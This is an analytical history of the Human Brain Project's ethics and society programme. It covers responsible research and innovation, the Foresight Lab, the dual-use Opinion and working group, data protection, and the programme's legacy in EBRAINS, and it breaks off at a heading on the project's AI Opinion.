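# The Human Brain Project's Ethics and Society Programme and Its Use as Experience for Governing AI

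## How the ethics programme was set up, 2010–2016

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European Union research programme that combined neuroscience with computing. It ran from October 2013 to 2023 and produced EBRAINS, a digital research infrastructure for neuroscientists. Unusually for a project of its size, it paid for an ethics programme out of its core budget, and philosophers, sociologists and specialists in public engagement worked as partners of the laboratories. Some who worked on the ethics programme, including Bernd Stahl and Inga Ulnicane, later drew on the experience when writing about governing artificial intelligence.

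### The project and the dispute of 2014

The European Commission chose the HBP as one of two "flagships", long and expensive programmes in emerging technology, alongside one on graphene. Rose, Aicardi and Reinsborough (2015), in *Foresight Report On Future Medicine*, list the HBP's three aims: to map neurological and psychiatric diseases biologically from clinical data, to develop a unified account of the brain from genes to behaviour, and to build new computers and robots modelled on the brain's circuitry. About 100 institutions set out to build six computing platforms toward these aims, for tasks such as simulating brain tissue and pooling hospital records.

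The Commission advertised one billion euros over the decade, much more than the money then available. The core project cost 72.5 million euros in its first 30 months, the "Ramp-Up Phase", and the Commission supplied 54 million of that.

The project was in dispute within a year. Its leaders, above all Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, and many neuroscientists did not believe them. In June 2014 the leadership submitted a plan for the next phase that cut a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories. Critics responded on 7 July with the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They objected to the project's narrow scientific goals and the quality of its governance, and pledged to boycott the HBP's partner schemes if the Commission ignored them. Scientific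 American counted more than 800 signatures.

In October the HBP's board of directors started a mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre, according to the slides in FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015). All but two of the mediation committee's 27 members sided with the critics on nearly every point. The committee found that a few scientists held too much power and told the directors to split the planned simulation into smaller pieces, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the board had already voted, on 26 February 2015, to disband the three-person executive committee. A 22-member board took its place. Zachary Mainen, one of the signatories, said in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform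 of the controversial Human Brain Project* that the practical effect was unclear.

The neuroscientists' complaint was not about ethics in the usual sense. Less than three weeks before the letter, Nikolas Rose, a sociologist in the ethics programme, had published an article on the project's social and ethical challenges, *The Human Brain Project* (2014). Its abstract lists the possibility of a unified knowledge of the brain, privacy, "dual use" (traditionally, the military use of civilian research), brain-computer interfaces, and the governance of emerging technologies. Only the first is close to the neuroscientists' complaint, and the list does not include the distribution of power inside the consortium. Even so, the dispute reshaped the ethics work. After the Commission's own review in January 2015, its officials wanted firmer control of legal and ethical compliance and wanted the HBP to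 win over neuroscientists outside the project. The ethics team ended up working on both.

### Responsible research and innovation

The programme's approach was called responsible research and innovation (RRI), which is meant to align research with society's needs and values while the research is under way. In René von Schomberg's influential definition, innovators and "societal actors" become responsive to each other, so that the people a technology will affect have some say in how it develops.

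RRI was partly a reaction to the Human Genome Project's model of funding studies of the "ethical, legal and social implications" of its science. Many scholars came to believe that these studies were mediocre and that the project ignored them. Advocates of RRI wanted social scientists to be involved while choices about the research were still being made.

The people who set up the programme knew that new technologies are hard to control, for a reason David Collingridge had described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1981). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

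The HBP team took its RRI method from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had adopted four activities known as AREA: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The team did not use the European Commission's version of RRI, which is a list of themes including gender, open access and science education.

Anticipation means describing the effects research might have, intended or not, without predicting which will occur. The HBP's Foresight Lab at King's College London did this when it asked what could go wrong once the project linked patient records in hospitals across Europe. Rose and colleagues recommended a formal privacy assessment and regular work on scenarios of misuse. Reflection means examining the purposes and assumptions behind the work, and the project's philosophers spent part of the first phase examining what their colleagues meant by "simulation". Engagement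 means opening such questions to other people. In January 2015 the Danish Board of Technology Foundation ran online debates on dual use and autonomous weapons, and *Foresight report on Future Neuroscience* (Rose, Aicardi and Reinsborough, 2015) drew on them.

Action means changing the research in response to all this. Before the HBP's platforms opened in March 2016, its ethics manager pressed for a working group on data protection. According to Rainey, Stahl and colleagues, in *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, the main result was the terms and conditions of the Collaboratory, the online workspace scientists would use to reach the platforms. Rules about access are the easier kind of action because they don't change the laboratories' research questions.

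### From a pillar to a subproject

Planning for the ethics work started three years before the project did. On 28 July 2010, at a meeting in Lausanne, Jean-Pierre Changeux of the Institut Pasteur and Yadin Dudai of the Weizmann Institute presented a "Society and Ethics Pillar" for what was then the Human Brain Simulation Project. They expected the public to worry about privacy and human uniqueness, and listed possible misuse by the military, the police, companies and criminals. According to Changeux, a small group around them had settled on its goals by November 2011: foresight, conceptual questions, public dialogue, awareness among researchers, and governance and regulation. The group also wanted someone to coordinate the work. The project's pilot report of April 2012 called for a policy of "Responsible Innovation".

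So the parts came first and the theory second. AREA happened to fit a structure that Changeux's group had already drawn up.

In the funded project the pillar became Subproject 12, Ethics and Society (SP12), one of 13 subprojects. Changeux led it with Kathinka Evers of Uppsala University, as both signed themselves in the preface to the Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023). For the second phase, which began in April 2016, it had five parts:

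- Foresight and researcher awareness, where the King's College team studied possible uses and effects of HBP research and took the resulting questions back to the scientists.
- Neuroethics and philosophy, which worked on concepts such as simulation and on consciousness in patients who cannot communicate.
- Public engagement, which consulted citizens and interested groups in many European countries.
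- Ethics management, which checked that research had the approvals it needed and wrote standard procedures.
- Scientific coordination, which ran the subproject and spoke for it elsewhere in the HBP.

Ethics management began as a unit for governance and regulation and grew much larger halfway through the first phase. Stahl, of De Montfort University in Leicester, worked on it and became the project's ethics director.

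In 2015 the HBP merged two earlier committees into an Ethics Advisory Board of independent experts, which operated alongside SP12. The board could respond to questions from inside the project or take up issues on its own initiative. Each scientific subproject also had an Ethics Rapporteur, usually a working researcher who knew the subproject's science well and was also responsible for noticing ethical problems in it.

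SP12 had about 3 million of the 72.5 million euros in the first 30 months, and 4 million of 89 million in the next 24 months. Its share rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.5 percent, and its annual funding rose from 1.2 million to 2 million euros while the compliance work was also expanding. EBRAINS puts the share at 3 to 5 percent for the project as a whole.

### From a laboratory to the directors

Rainey and colleagues describe the route a concern was meant to take. For example, an HBP roboticist who worried that a control system could end up in a weapon could say so in the self-assessment questionnaire sent out for every research task, or tell the subproject's rapporteur. (A member of the public could raise the same worry on a website called the Point of Registration, or PORE.) The rapporteur would take it to the ethics managers and the Advisory Board. An ethics manager would then propose it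 for the Ethics Map, a chart that plots how likely an issue is to arise against its likely effect on society, and SP12's steering committee would discuss the proposal.

If a concern were about animal experiments, the ethics managers would ask for the approval papers and file them in a registry. Where no settled rule applies, they draft an action plan and agree it with the scientists in charge. The plan lists the affected tasks, the open questions, the actions to take and a schedule for review. Meanwhile, the Advisory Board can advise the project's Science and Infrastructure Board, and under the reformed governance SP12 can also make formal recommendations to that board. If the board adopts a recommendation, the ethics managers monitor what happens.

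The directors could also decline to act. The Advisory Board only advised, and each laboratory remained answerable to its local ethics committee. The arrangement created a record, which made it harder to lose track of a problem. Rainey and colleagues report that submissions arrived through PORE, but they give no count and describe no case in which a submission led the directors to change a line of research.

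The Graphene Flagship, launched in the same month as the HBP, had no comparable ethics programme. Its managers handled ethics along with law, finance and administration, and its advisory council dealt mainly with intellectual property and partnerships. A team of nanoscientists led a work package on whether graphene-based materials harm people, animals or the environment. Christine Aicardi, Michael Reinsborough and Nikolas Rose of the Foresight Lab, who drew this comparison, knew of no other big science project with ethics mechanisms as integrated as the HBP's. They compared how the projects were organised, which does not show whether graphene research turned out any less responsible. The two projects also faced different risks, and the toxicity of a material is easier to test than the misuse of a brain model.

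### How the Foresight Lab worked

The Foresight Lab described several plausible futures rather than predicting the single most probable one. It looked mostly three to ten years ahead and asked which present decisions might lead to each future. It wrote three reports in the first phase, on medicine, on neuroscience, and on computing and robotics.

The Foresight Lab usually began by reading and interviewing leading scientists. It then held at least two webinars with the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, each for 25 to 35 invited people. For some topics, lab members also wrote vignettes, short fictional scenes from the near future, to prompt debate among researchers and outsiders at a workshop. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues recall in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020* that the lab first tried this at a seminar on future medicine in October 2014.

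The work on future neuroscience went differently. The lab had meant to study rival ways of building brain models, "bottom-up" from data or "top-down" from theory, and the Fondation Brocher's *Future Neuroscience and the Human Brain Project* (2015) announced a workshop on social and ethical issues, which the Swiss foundation would host. Then the Commission told the HBP to build a community of users. In the spring of 2015 two HBP laboratories invited modellers and experimentalists to London to discuss one region of the brain, and a member of the lab attended. The lab was invited in good part because a doctoral student doing ethnographic fieldwork in one of the HBP's simulation laboratories had earned some trust. The meeting convinced the lab that building a community was the HBP's pressing problem, and it changed its topic. It also dropped the vignettes. Rose and colleagues explain that it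 now started from the scenario that the reviewers and mediators had written.

The workshop took place at Hermance on 11–13 June 2015. King's College London's *Future Neuroscience and the Human Brain Project* (2015) lists 33 participants, who were builders of the HBP's platforms and of other modelling platforms, along with some social scientists and ethicists. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. After a day and a half of short talks, they split into four working groups, and on the last morning they sketched a roadmap.

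Much of the discussion was about why neuroscientists do not share data. Researchers who have spent months training animals fear that a stranger will publish first from their recordings. One remedy was to attach a provenance record to each dataset, showing who made it and how, so that junior scientists and data curators could claim credit. Participants recognised that an employer could also use this record to measure how hard someone works. They also concluded that nobody should aspire to "one model to rule them all", a participant's phrase for what outsiders suspected the HBP of planning.

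Aicardi and colleagues say this work started the conversation that brought The Virtual Brain, an outside modelling project, into the HBP, where it became a key component. This result, which they call unexpected, was a real effect on the science, but an odd one for an ethics programme. The list included no patient organisation. The report that followed dealt with fairness among scientists and set aside long-term effects on society, partly as too speculative. The lab was also helping with a task that the Commission had already given the project's directors. The scientists listened because they needed the lab's help, so their listening is weaker evidence that the lab could have talked them out of a plan they liked.

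### What the lab found difficult

Aicardi, Reinsborough and Rose described the difficulties they had in their own work in a 2018 journal article about the first 30 months, and warned readers that their view was partial and biased. Their admissions are more useful than the more flattering passages, and I would not rely on passages such as the suggestion that any eventual success of the HBP's open modelling infrastructure would be partly their doing.

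Scientists unexpectedly used the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to do nothing. They agreed that nobody could foresee the uses of basic research, and concluded that dealing with those uses was someone else's job. Rose and colleagues noted in their neuroscience report that the same insight might go into an artificial limb or a military drone. Many researchers worried about military uses, but they seldom thought this had any bearing on their own work in the HBP. Their position has some merit, since a single scientist cannot control what others do with a published result. Aicardi, Reinsborough and Rose thought this was part of the problem, because when an organisation takes no responsibility of its own, individuals must either take on all of it or deny that there is any.

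Timing was another problem. Changeux and Dudai had presented their pillar in 2010, which was early by normal standards but five years late for some of the laboratories involved. The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which supplied part of the HBP's brain simulation, dated from 2005, as did the SpiNNaker computing project in Manchester and the forerunner of its counterpart in Heidelberg.

Some people inside and outside the project also assumed that, because there was an ethics subproject, somebody else was doing the ethics. The team repeatedly had to correct them. When asked who was responsible for ethics in the HBP, Rainey and colleagues usually answered, "You are!" They described their own task as "meta-responsibility", which meant making sure that other people could meet their responsibilities and did.

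That task included auditing, and the two parts of SP12 disagreed about it. The foresight team depended on scientists talking freely, and feared they would stop if they mistook a sociologist for an inspector. It wanted to keep its informal contacts well apart from the checking of permits, which it considered peripheral to RRI. Rainey and colleagues regarded ethics management as the "act" in AREA, which they thought other advocates of RRI neglected, and found researchers largely happy to discuss ethics with them. In each account people describe their own unit (Reinsborough co-wrote both), and neither includes a survey of the scientists. Both groups agreed that turning recommendations into action was the hard part. In 2018 the foresight team believed it had so far kept compliance from crowding out the rest of the programme, but the project's list of lessons in FLAG-ERA's *RRI in SGA3* (2021)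 included the tendency of compliance to dominate.

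## What the programme did and what it left behind, 2016–2026

The ethics team could not work on every issue the HBP raised, so in the first phase it chose four or five topics after talks with the scientists and the Ethics Advisory Board. Its main products were three "Opinions", collective documents that made recommendations to the project on data protection, dual use and, in 2021, AI. The team went furthest beyond legal compliance on dual use. The dual-use Opinion is the best documented of the three, and after it the project's directors set up a standing group made up largely of the project's own scientists.

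### Why the EU's rules missed the problem

EU rules barred the HBP from military research. Horizon 2020, the EU programme that funded it from 2016, required "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and applicants completed an ethics checklist to show they complied. The US BRAIN Initiative, by contrast, has received some of its money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Ulnicane (2020), in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, explains why the rule did little for a project like the HBP. The Commission had borrowed its definition of dual use from export control, where officials decide whether something may leave the country. The definition therefore covers goods, software and technologies normally used for civilian purposes that might also have military applications or help spread weapons of mass destruction. Scientists doing basic research usually have no such product,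 and many concluded that dual use did not concern them. The rule also applies to the aim of the research, not its later use. A laboratory may develop a generic technology that armies would want, and even work with military partners, as long as its own research has a clear civil focus.

The checklist had a separate question about results that someone could misuse "for unethical purposes", so the rules partly addressed the problem. Ulnicane's objection is stronger against the definition than against the checklist as a whole.

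The team began work on an alternative in 2015. On 10 and 11 March 2016 it held an expert seminar with the HBP's theoretical neuroscientists. According to the seminar programme in the Danish Board of Technology's *Dual use, future computing, neurorobotics and the Human Brain Project*, HBP researchers described their brain-inspired robots and chips, and outsiders responded, including Jürgen Altmann of Dortmund, who warned of dangers to peace, and an agent from the FBI's weapons-of-mass-destruction directorate. The organisers asked how scientists dealt with dual use in their own work and what influence they could have on military applications. The organisers planned to turn the answers into a policy brief for the HBP.

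Four members of the Foresight Lab then argued, in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Dual Use* (2018), that regulators should stop sorting research into civilian and military and look for harmful uses in four domains:

- Political: authorities use neuroscience to manage what people think or do. In a 2015 experiment, researchers passed a weak current through volunteers' scalps and reported less bias against outsiders. A government could try to shift attitudes toward a minority or a protest movement in the same way.
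- Security: police or troops use "calmatives", drugs that act on the nervous system to incapacitate people. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an exemption for law enforcement. Many of the hostages rescued from a Russian theatre in 2002 died of fentanyl overdoses.
- Intelligence: agencies use brain scans to detect lies, or brain-inspired computing to recognise faces in video.
- Military: an implant that lets a paralysed patient move a prosthetic arm could, in theory, let one soldier control several distant robots.

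The categories cover users whom the old test leaves out. A police force that sprays a sedative at a crowd is arguably a civilian user, and so is a political party that buys brain research to target voters. But the categories only help a reviewer identify uses to examine. Somebody still has to judge each case, because governments also try to change behaviour with anti-smoking campaigns, which the four authors agreed raise few ethical concerns. One respondent in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* welcomed more precision about political, security and intelligence uses but had reservations about the military domain. An ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania thought military neuroscience should be as open as possible, because much of the fear of misuse comes from not knowing what armed forces have developed.

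### The Opinion and its working group

Two kinds of consultation fed into the Opinion. One, with the public, involved 2,289 people in 12 countries, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*. They answered questions online, and the Board's *We ask European citizens* explains that the organisers planned to use the answers to focus full-day meetings in four countries. At those meetings, citizens would discuss whether there was research that the HBP should not do at all.

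The team also took a draft to laboratories whose work seemed more likely to raise concerns. *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) describes two such workshops, in 2017 and 2018. The organisers kept each to about 20 people and promised not to publish what anyone said. They worked closely with doctoral students and early-career researchers, who did most of the research. The scientists suggested using science-fiction scenarios. The organisers based these on the laboratory's field and on recent events, but kept them hypothetical so that nobody had to defend their own project. Many participants worried about open access because the HBP was building an infrastructure for outsiders and could not be sure who would use it or for what.

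Afterwards, according to Ulnicane and colleagues, the teams involved changed how they reported the implications of their work in their ethics self-assessments. This was a small change in what scientists did, but the self-assessments are internal documents, so the only evidence for it is the organisers' account.

In the Opinion, published on 21 December 2018, the team defined "dual use of concern" as research for use in the four domains that either could threaten people's peace, health, safety, security or well-being, or is undertaken "without responsible regard to such potential uses". Under the last clause, carelessness is a reason for concern even when nobody can yet identify a specific harm.

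The team recommended that the HBP assess its research for such uses, ensure responsible use of its data and services, consider on what conditions to work with institutions that take military money, and teach its scientists about the subject. It also recommended that the EU base its policies on more than researchers' intentions and set up an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with potential in the four domains. Research Professional News reported that the team thought open science, another of the project's commitments, made it difficult to manage the applications of brain research responsibly. In 2020 Ulnicane, who by then co-chaired the HBP's working group on dual use, was still urging the EU to broaden its definition of dual use.

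The HBP's directors set up that working group in December 2018 and gave it a written mandate and resources. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*, its job was to evaluate research across the project and to spread the Opinion's recommendations to governments and research associations. Most members were the subprojects' Ethics Rapporteurs. The group met online for an hour every two months, usually with about 15 people attending.

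The group added dual use to the "one-pager", the short self-assessment that each rapporteur wrote every year, and drew up a shared document of definitions and questions. Rapporteurs could collect the answers however they liked. Some surveyed their colleagues, some raised it at meetings, and some had to do most of the thinking alone. Surveys could work badly because people understood "dual use" in the old civilian–military sense and replied that they had none. The rapporteurs then discussed their answers with the leaders of their subproject, the ethics team and the Advisory Board.

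Ulnicane and colleagues also report other difficulties. Some researchers called misuse very remote and others said that anything can be misused, and both answers ended the discussion. Some may have kept quiet because they feared that admitting a risk would harm their research. The laboratory workshops took too much time to repeat in more than 100 laboratories. The rapporteurs had other jobs, so the group chose a "light" approach, which limited how deeply it could go into any issue. It met for one hour six times a year, for a project with some 500 researchers.

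The group also turned down requests for a checklist, arguing that nobody can list the issues in an emerging science beforehand, so people have to keep discussing them as the research develops. This is plausible, but without fixed criteria an outsider cannot easily tell whether a review was any good. Ulnicane and colleagues describe no case in which the group changed, restricted or stopped a piece of research. Perhaps no research in the HBP called for it. But the team had widened the definition to include early-stage work, and the article gives no example of a danger that was identified only because of the change.

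### Data protection and the public

The data protection Opinion came earlier, in 2016 or 2017 (members of the team give different years). The *Opinion and Action Plan on Data Protection and Privacy* recommended building data protection into the project's data governance, adopting a formal privacy model for anonymisation, and designing systems with privacy in mind from the start. The HBP later had a Data Governance Working Group, committees to review requests for access, and a data protection officer, Simisola Akintoye, a lecturer in law at De Montfort University. In the HBP's 2023 anthology, Damian Eke also lists encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

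It is unclear how much of this was due to the Opinion. *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2021) links the officer's post to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The law got researchers' attention and made it possible to shift resources to the post.

The effect of public engagement is even harder to trace. The HBP consulted more than 3,300 citizens in three large rounds during its first seven years, most of them apparently on dual use. The results went into the Opinions, but Stahl and colleagues write that it was then hard to follow any one recommendation as it passed between partners and working groups.

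In a final round in 2021 and 2022, the Danish Board of Technology tried to fix this by bringing citizens and experts together. More than 450 citizens and 25 experts in six countries discussed "disease signatures", patterns in data that might identify a brain disorder. The citizens met alone in the morning so that the experts would not sway them, then worked with the experts. They asked for five things, including clearer consent forms, more research on prevention and more money for overlooked diseases. Their most concrete request was for an independent European board to "oversee and control" the collection and sharing of data. The organisers, writing in the Human Brain Project's anthology, called such a board a possible solution and suggested that the project's existing data governance framework might serve instead. Since the organisers treated this request as one option among several, it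 isn't surprising that the consultation's influence is hard to find.

### What the team thought it had learned

Stahl and colleagues' 2021 article, written after eight years on the project, is the fullest account of what went wrong. They found that compliance tended to crowd out other concerns. Scientists know how to deal with legal duties, which have deadlines and penalties, but no deadline or penalty makes them consider the chance that someone might create artificial consciousness. The article argues that compliance still belongs in RRI, because laws often express what society wants, but that RRI involves more than compliance.

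Some scientists questioned the ethics team's mandate to make recommendations to the project, and whether the Opinions should be public. Scientists in the governing bodies then proposed taking the recommendations on dual use and AI further as joint work with the ethics team. This may have been the most useful outcome of the dispute, since it gave the scientists a share in the follow-up, though it also gave them more control over it.

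The ethics team's philosophers, lawyers and sociologists also disagreed among themselves. They never settled what RRI meant, and they argued about it again while writing the article. This mattered whenever the project expected a single position from them, because somebody had to decide whose position it would be. Scientists objected on ethical grounds to bureaucracy that used up the time and freedom they needed for research. RRI scholars rarely count this as an ethical issue, which Stahl and colleagues concede is a blind spot.

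They also concede that they could not prove success. The project counted papers, workshops and ethics approvals, but they doubted that these numbers were good measures of quality or lasting effect. The figures for the training programme, for example, don't show whether anyone did their research differently. George Ogoh reports in the anthology that the team built 17 modules and beat its target of 150 participants by 70 percent, which makes about 255 people. More than 90 percent of those who gave feedback were satisfied, but only about half of the participants gave any.

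The best evidence of change is in posts and procedures, namely the working group and its mandate, the dual-use question in the yearly self-assessments, and the data protection officer. The only measured outcome is women's share of scientific leadership positions in the HBP, which Karin Grasenick and Pilar Flores Romero report in the anthology rose from 16 percent in September 2017 to 36 percent in January 2022. They take this large rise as proof that the project's approach to equality worked, but they offer no comparison with similar projects. The HBP also replaced its 12 subprojects with nine work packages in 2020, which presumably changed who held the leading posts. Claims that the programme raised awareness or changed the research culture rest on the team's own judgement.

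### What outsiders thought

The European Commission's ethics reviews are the closest thing to an official assessment of the programme. William Knight, who managed ethics compliance, writes in the Human Brain Project's anthology that early reviews were unsatisfactory because the project's records did not cover all of its research. The team responded by collecting details of every task and working more closely with the scientists. In May 2022, at the next-to-last review, the HBP got the top rating, "excellent", for the first time. This improvement over a decade suggests that the ethics managers could eventually account for the work of more than 100 institutions. By Knight's account, the improvement was mainly in compliance, the part of the work that the team least wanted to be known for.

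Independent scholars have written less. In a 2018 article that Ulnicane quotes, Marcello Ienca and two colleagues called one of the HBP's dual-use webinars "a first promising step" towards raising awareness. Stahl and colleagues cite another 2018 article, by Maasen, as criticism of their work "in general terms". They say such criticism is not surprising given how hard it is to demonstrate culture change, but they do not explain or answer Maasen's argument.

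René von Schomberg, whose definition of RRI the programme's work reflects, gave a more specific criticism in an essay for the anthology. He thought the HBP had made research more responsible but had hardly touched innovation. In his view, its technology-transfer office seemed to assume that anything with commercial potential deserved support. He feared that companies would use the HBP's open data to sell brain-stimulation devices whose algorithms were secret and whose effects nobody understood, and he proposed a code of conduct that could be tied to licences. The team had seen part of this gap. Stahl and colleagues had planned a method for judging commercial uses, and the project held a workshop on technology transfer in November 2022. The final summit was only four months later, which left little time to apply the results.

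Three early members of the ethics advisory committees, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, were more critical of their own work. They recall in the anthology that they began with a vague mandate and spent their first period working out what to do. As a few unpaid volunteers, they never had an overview of all the personal data that HBP teams were collecting. They considered the channels for raising concerns a success, but found no remedy for exaggerated promises or for the sense that the project was too big to fail. They also suspected that ethics programmes, like scientists, oversell themselves to compete for money.

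### What passed to EBRAINS

In April 2020 the HBP broke up its ethics subproject. One work package kept the RRI name and took charge of dual use, public engagement, neuroethics and diversity. The HBP moved other tasks, such as data governance, compliance and some of the philosophy, into the scientific and infrastructure work packages, hoping that ethics would become part of everyday work there. The Foresight Lab, which existed to think about the long term, closed the same year, three years before the project ended.

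Stahl and colleagues called their plan for the period after the funding ended "responsibility by design". RRI normally stops when its project stops, so they wanted to build it into what the project left behind. Here that meant EBRAINS's committees, data rules and user training, and a community of outsiders with some say over its priorities. Their larger ambition was for RRI to influence whether a project starts at all, because it is usually introduced after the main decisions, when it can only "legitimise and shape these initiatives on the margins". This part of the idea could not be tested on EBRAINS, because the plan to build EBRAINS was already in place.

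They expected legal duties to carry over into EBRAINS more easily than foresight or public engagement, because the member states that pay for the infrastructure would ask what was really required. They added that the results would appear only after RRI funding had ended, when it would be nobody's job to measure them.

A task force formed in early 2021 wrote an "Ethics and Society Vision", which EBRAINS's board of directors adopted, and helped to outline an Ethics and Society Committee. The team also left an online toolkit. In one of its tools, EBRAINS's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, a fictional character introduces the wider definition of dual use, and the user works through anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. Ulnicane and colleagues had argued that no standard toolkit could deal with the variety of issues in a project like theirs, but the team would be gone by the end of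 2023, and a toolkit, unlike a workshop, could be used without them. Ogoh doubted that users would find the training materials, or see their point, unless EBRAINS required the training, but also worried that a requirement would revive complaints about "ethics policing".

The committee has survived, and EBRAINS (2025) lists eight members, including Ulnicane, now at Cambridge, and Ienca, who had praised the HBP's webinar. Three of the eight, including the neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss, were also listed in EBRAINS (2024). In March 2026 the committee published a guide for the public on protecting their brain data, co-written with the International Brain Initiative's *Neuroethics Working Group* and available on the group's page. The committee advises EBRAINS but does not have the power to control data that the citizens of 2022 wanted for their European board.

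People from the programme also hold or recently held positions outside the committee. Lars Klüver of the Danish Board of Technology, a former deputy leader of the ethics subproject, was on the management board listed by EBRAINS (2024). The Danish Board of Technology was also a full member of the association that year.

It is less certain whether the programme's procedures and working groups survived. Knight wrote in 2023 that EBRAINS had taken over the HBP's compliance process. *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* (Guerrero, 2023) could still draw on Ethics Rapporteurs from across the work packages, including one from EBRAINS. There is no clear public evidence that the rapporteurs or the dual-use group were still active in 2025 or 2026, or that EBRAINS still asks scientists the yearly question about misuse.

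## Artificial intelligence and brain-inspired computing inside the project, 2015–2022

The HBP promised computers and robots modelled on the brain, and some of its laboratories used machine learning, although it did not set out to be an AI project. The ethics team began discussing intelligent machines with outside experts in 2015. In 2021, after EU ethics reviewers asked about AI, the team also surveyed the project's researchers about the systems they were already building or using.

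### Brain-inspired machines

In an ordinary computer, the processor and memory are separate, and moving data between them takes time and energy. A brain stores much of what it has learned in the strengths of the same connections that carry signals between its neurons. Neuromorphic computers copy this to some extent. They have many simple units with memory nearby, which send each other brief pulses called spikes. A unit that receives no spikes does little computation, which saves power.

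The HBP offered researchers two of these machines. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, uses digital processors to calculate what each neuron in a model would do. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons but run faster than real ones. Guerrero puts the maximum power of the large SpiNNaker machine at 100 kilowatts and says that BrainScaleS generally uses orders of magnitude less.

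Neuroscientists could use both machines to run models of neural networks, but Katrin Amunts and eight other HBP scientists were also interested in AI. In a 2019 overview, *The Human Brain Project*, they counted new spike-based learning algorithms among the project's breakthroughs. Researchers had run these algorithms on neuromorphic computers, hoping to develop general-purpose tools for a new generation of AI.

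The HBP also built the Neurorobotics Platform, software that connects a model of part of the brain to a real or simulated robot. For example, the model might move a robot's arm toward an object. Sensors register whether the hand arrived, and the result goes back into the model and affects the next movement. Researchers call this a closed loop. It lets them check whether a brain model produces sensible behaviour when its actions change its sensory input.

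The project had more control over how its hardware was used than over how its software was used. According to Guerrero, users of the neuromorphic services had to sign an agreement that ruled out dual use of concern. The Neurorobotics Platform's open-source licence did not let its developers forbid particular uses, so they added a disclaimer to their website and suggested an analysis of risks and benefits. The SpiNNaker team had so far sold or lent its hardware under a strict academic licence, but the UK research contract that paid for the hardware did not require the team to keep doing so.

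### Foresight about intelligent machines

On 9 October 2015 the Danish Board of Technology and the Foresight Lab held an online debate about this work, recorded in the Board's *The future of robotics, brains and ICT*. The HBP invited outside experts to discuss the ethical, social and technical issues. Peter Asaro of The New School in New York wrote a piece called "Are the robots coming for our brain?", and Anna Lührs of the Jülich research centre wrote a commentary. The lab drew on the debate for its 2016 report on computing and robotics.

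Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018) then considered the existential risk from general AI in *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*. This is the danger that machines with broad, human-like abilities could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They also considered the nearer hazards of specialised AI. Their article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures* that grew largely out of a 2016 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk.

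Members of the HBP's foresight and ethics management teams wrote from inside a project that, in their words, "could make a significant contribution" to AI. They used machine intelligence as a case to show how the HBP dealt with ethical questions in general, and they offered policymakers "practice-based evidence" about this process, along with an assessment of its limits. The article is therefore mainly about how an organisation can notice and discuss a danger. This experience has little bearing on how likely the danger is or whether the organisation could prevent it.

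Nobody knew which line of research would lead to more general machines, so it was reasonable to think that the HBP might matter to the future of AI. However, the systems that transformed AI over the following years were large neural networks that companies trained on conventional chips, and they owed little to brain simulation or neuromorphic hardware. A foresight team inside one project was badly placed to predict this, because the scientists it talked to most were working on something else. Even if the team had predicted it, the HBP's procedures might have slowed or redirected a dangerous project within the consortium, but they did not apply to companies outside it.

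### Neurorobotics

*Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye et al., 2020) covered a narrower field. Members of the ethics programme wrote it with HBP roboticists, and asked which distinctive issues neurorobotics might raise and whether existing mechanisms were good enough to deal with them.

They started from likely uses. Industrial robots have to move slowly near people for safety, so sharing a task with them is impractical. A robot that could reliably estimate where a worker's body was could move faster without hurting anyone. In medicine, researchers could connect a model of the brain areas affected by Parkinson's disease to a simulated body and see how a fault in the circuitry leads to a movement disorder. This might also reduce the number of animal experiments. Better robots would also increase some existing worries, including those about worker safety and the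 loss of jobs to machines.

Aicardi and colleagues looked for gaps in three areas. On dual use they repeated the team's case against the EU's definition. The other two were more particular to the field:

- Partnerships with industry: companies might want to patent a control system copied from the human brain, or even from one person's brain, and nobody had settled whether they should be able to. Industry can also outspend public funders. Neurorobotics could therefore drift toward products that companies want and away from questions about the brain, while taxpayers carried the cost of research that failed.
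- Data governance: a neurorobotics experiment combines brain models, sensor readings and simulation results, each with its own history. Mislabelled data could cause a privacy breach or make the experiment impossible to repeat. Scientists are also under pressure to share data openly while keeping personal information private.

They concluded that the ethical issues were "neither radically novel nor surprising" and did not necessarily warrant immediate intervention. This seems right about job losses and military robots, which people have discussed for decades. It seems less right about their own example of a patent on the workings of one person's brain. Gene patents are a precedent, as they say, but a gene is usually common to many people.

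The article gives a less developed answer to its other question, about the existing mechanisms. It calls the HBP's procedures "a robust starting point" and leaves the practical next steps to later work. Several of its authors ran those procedures, and it does not follow a neurorobotics project through them to see whether the procedures caught any problems.

### The Opinion on AI

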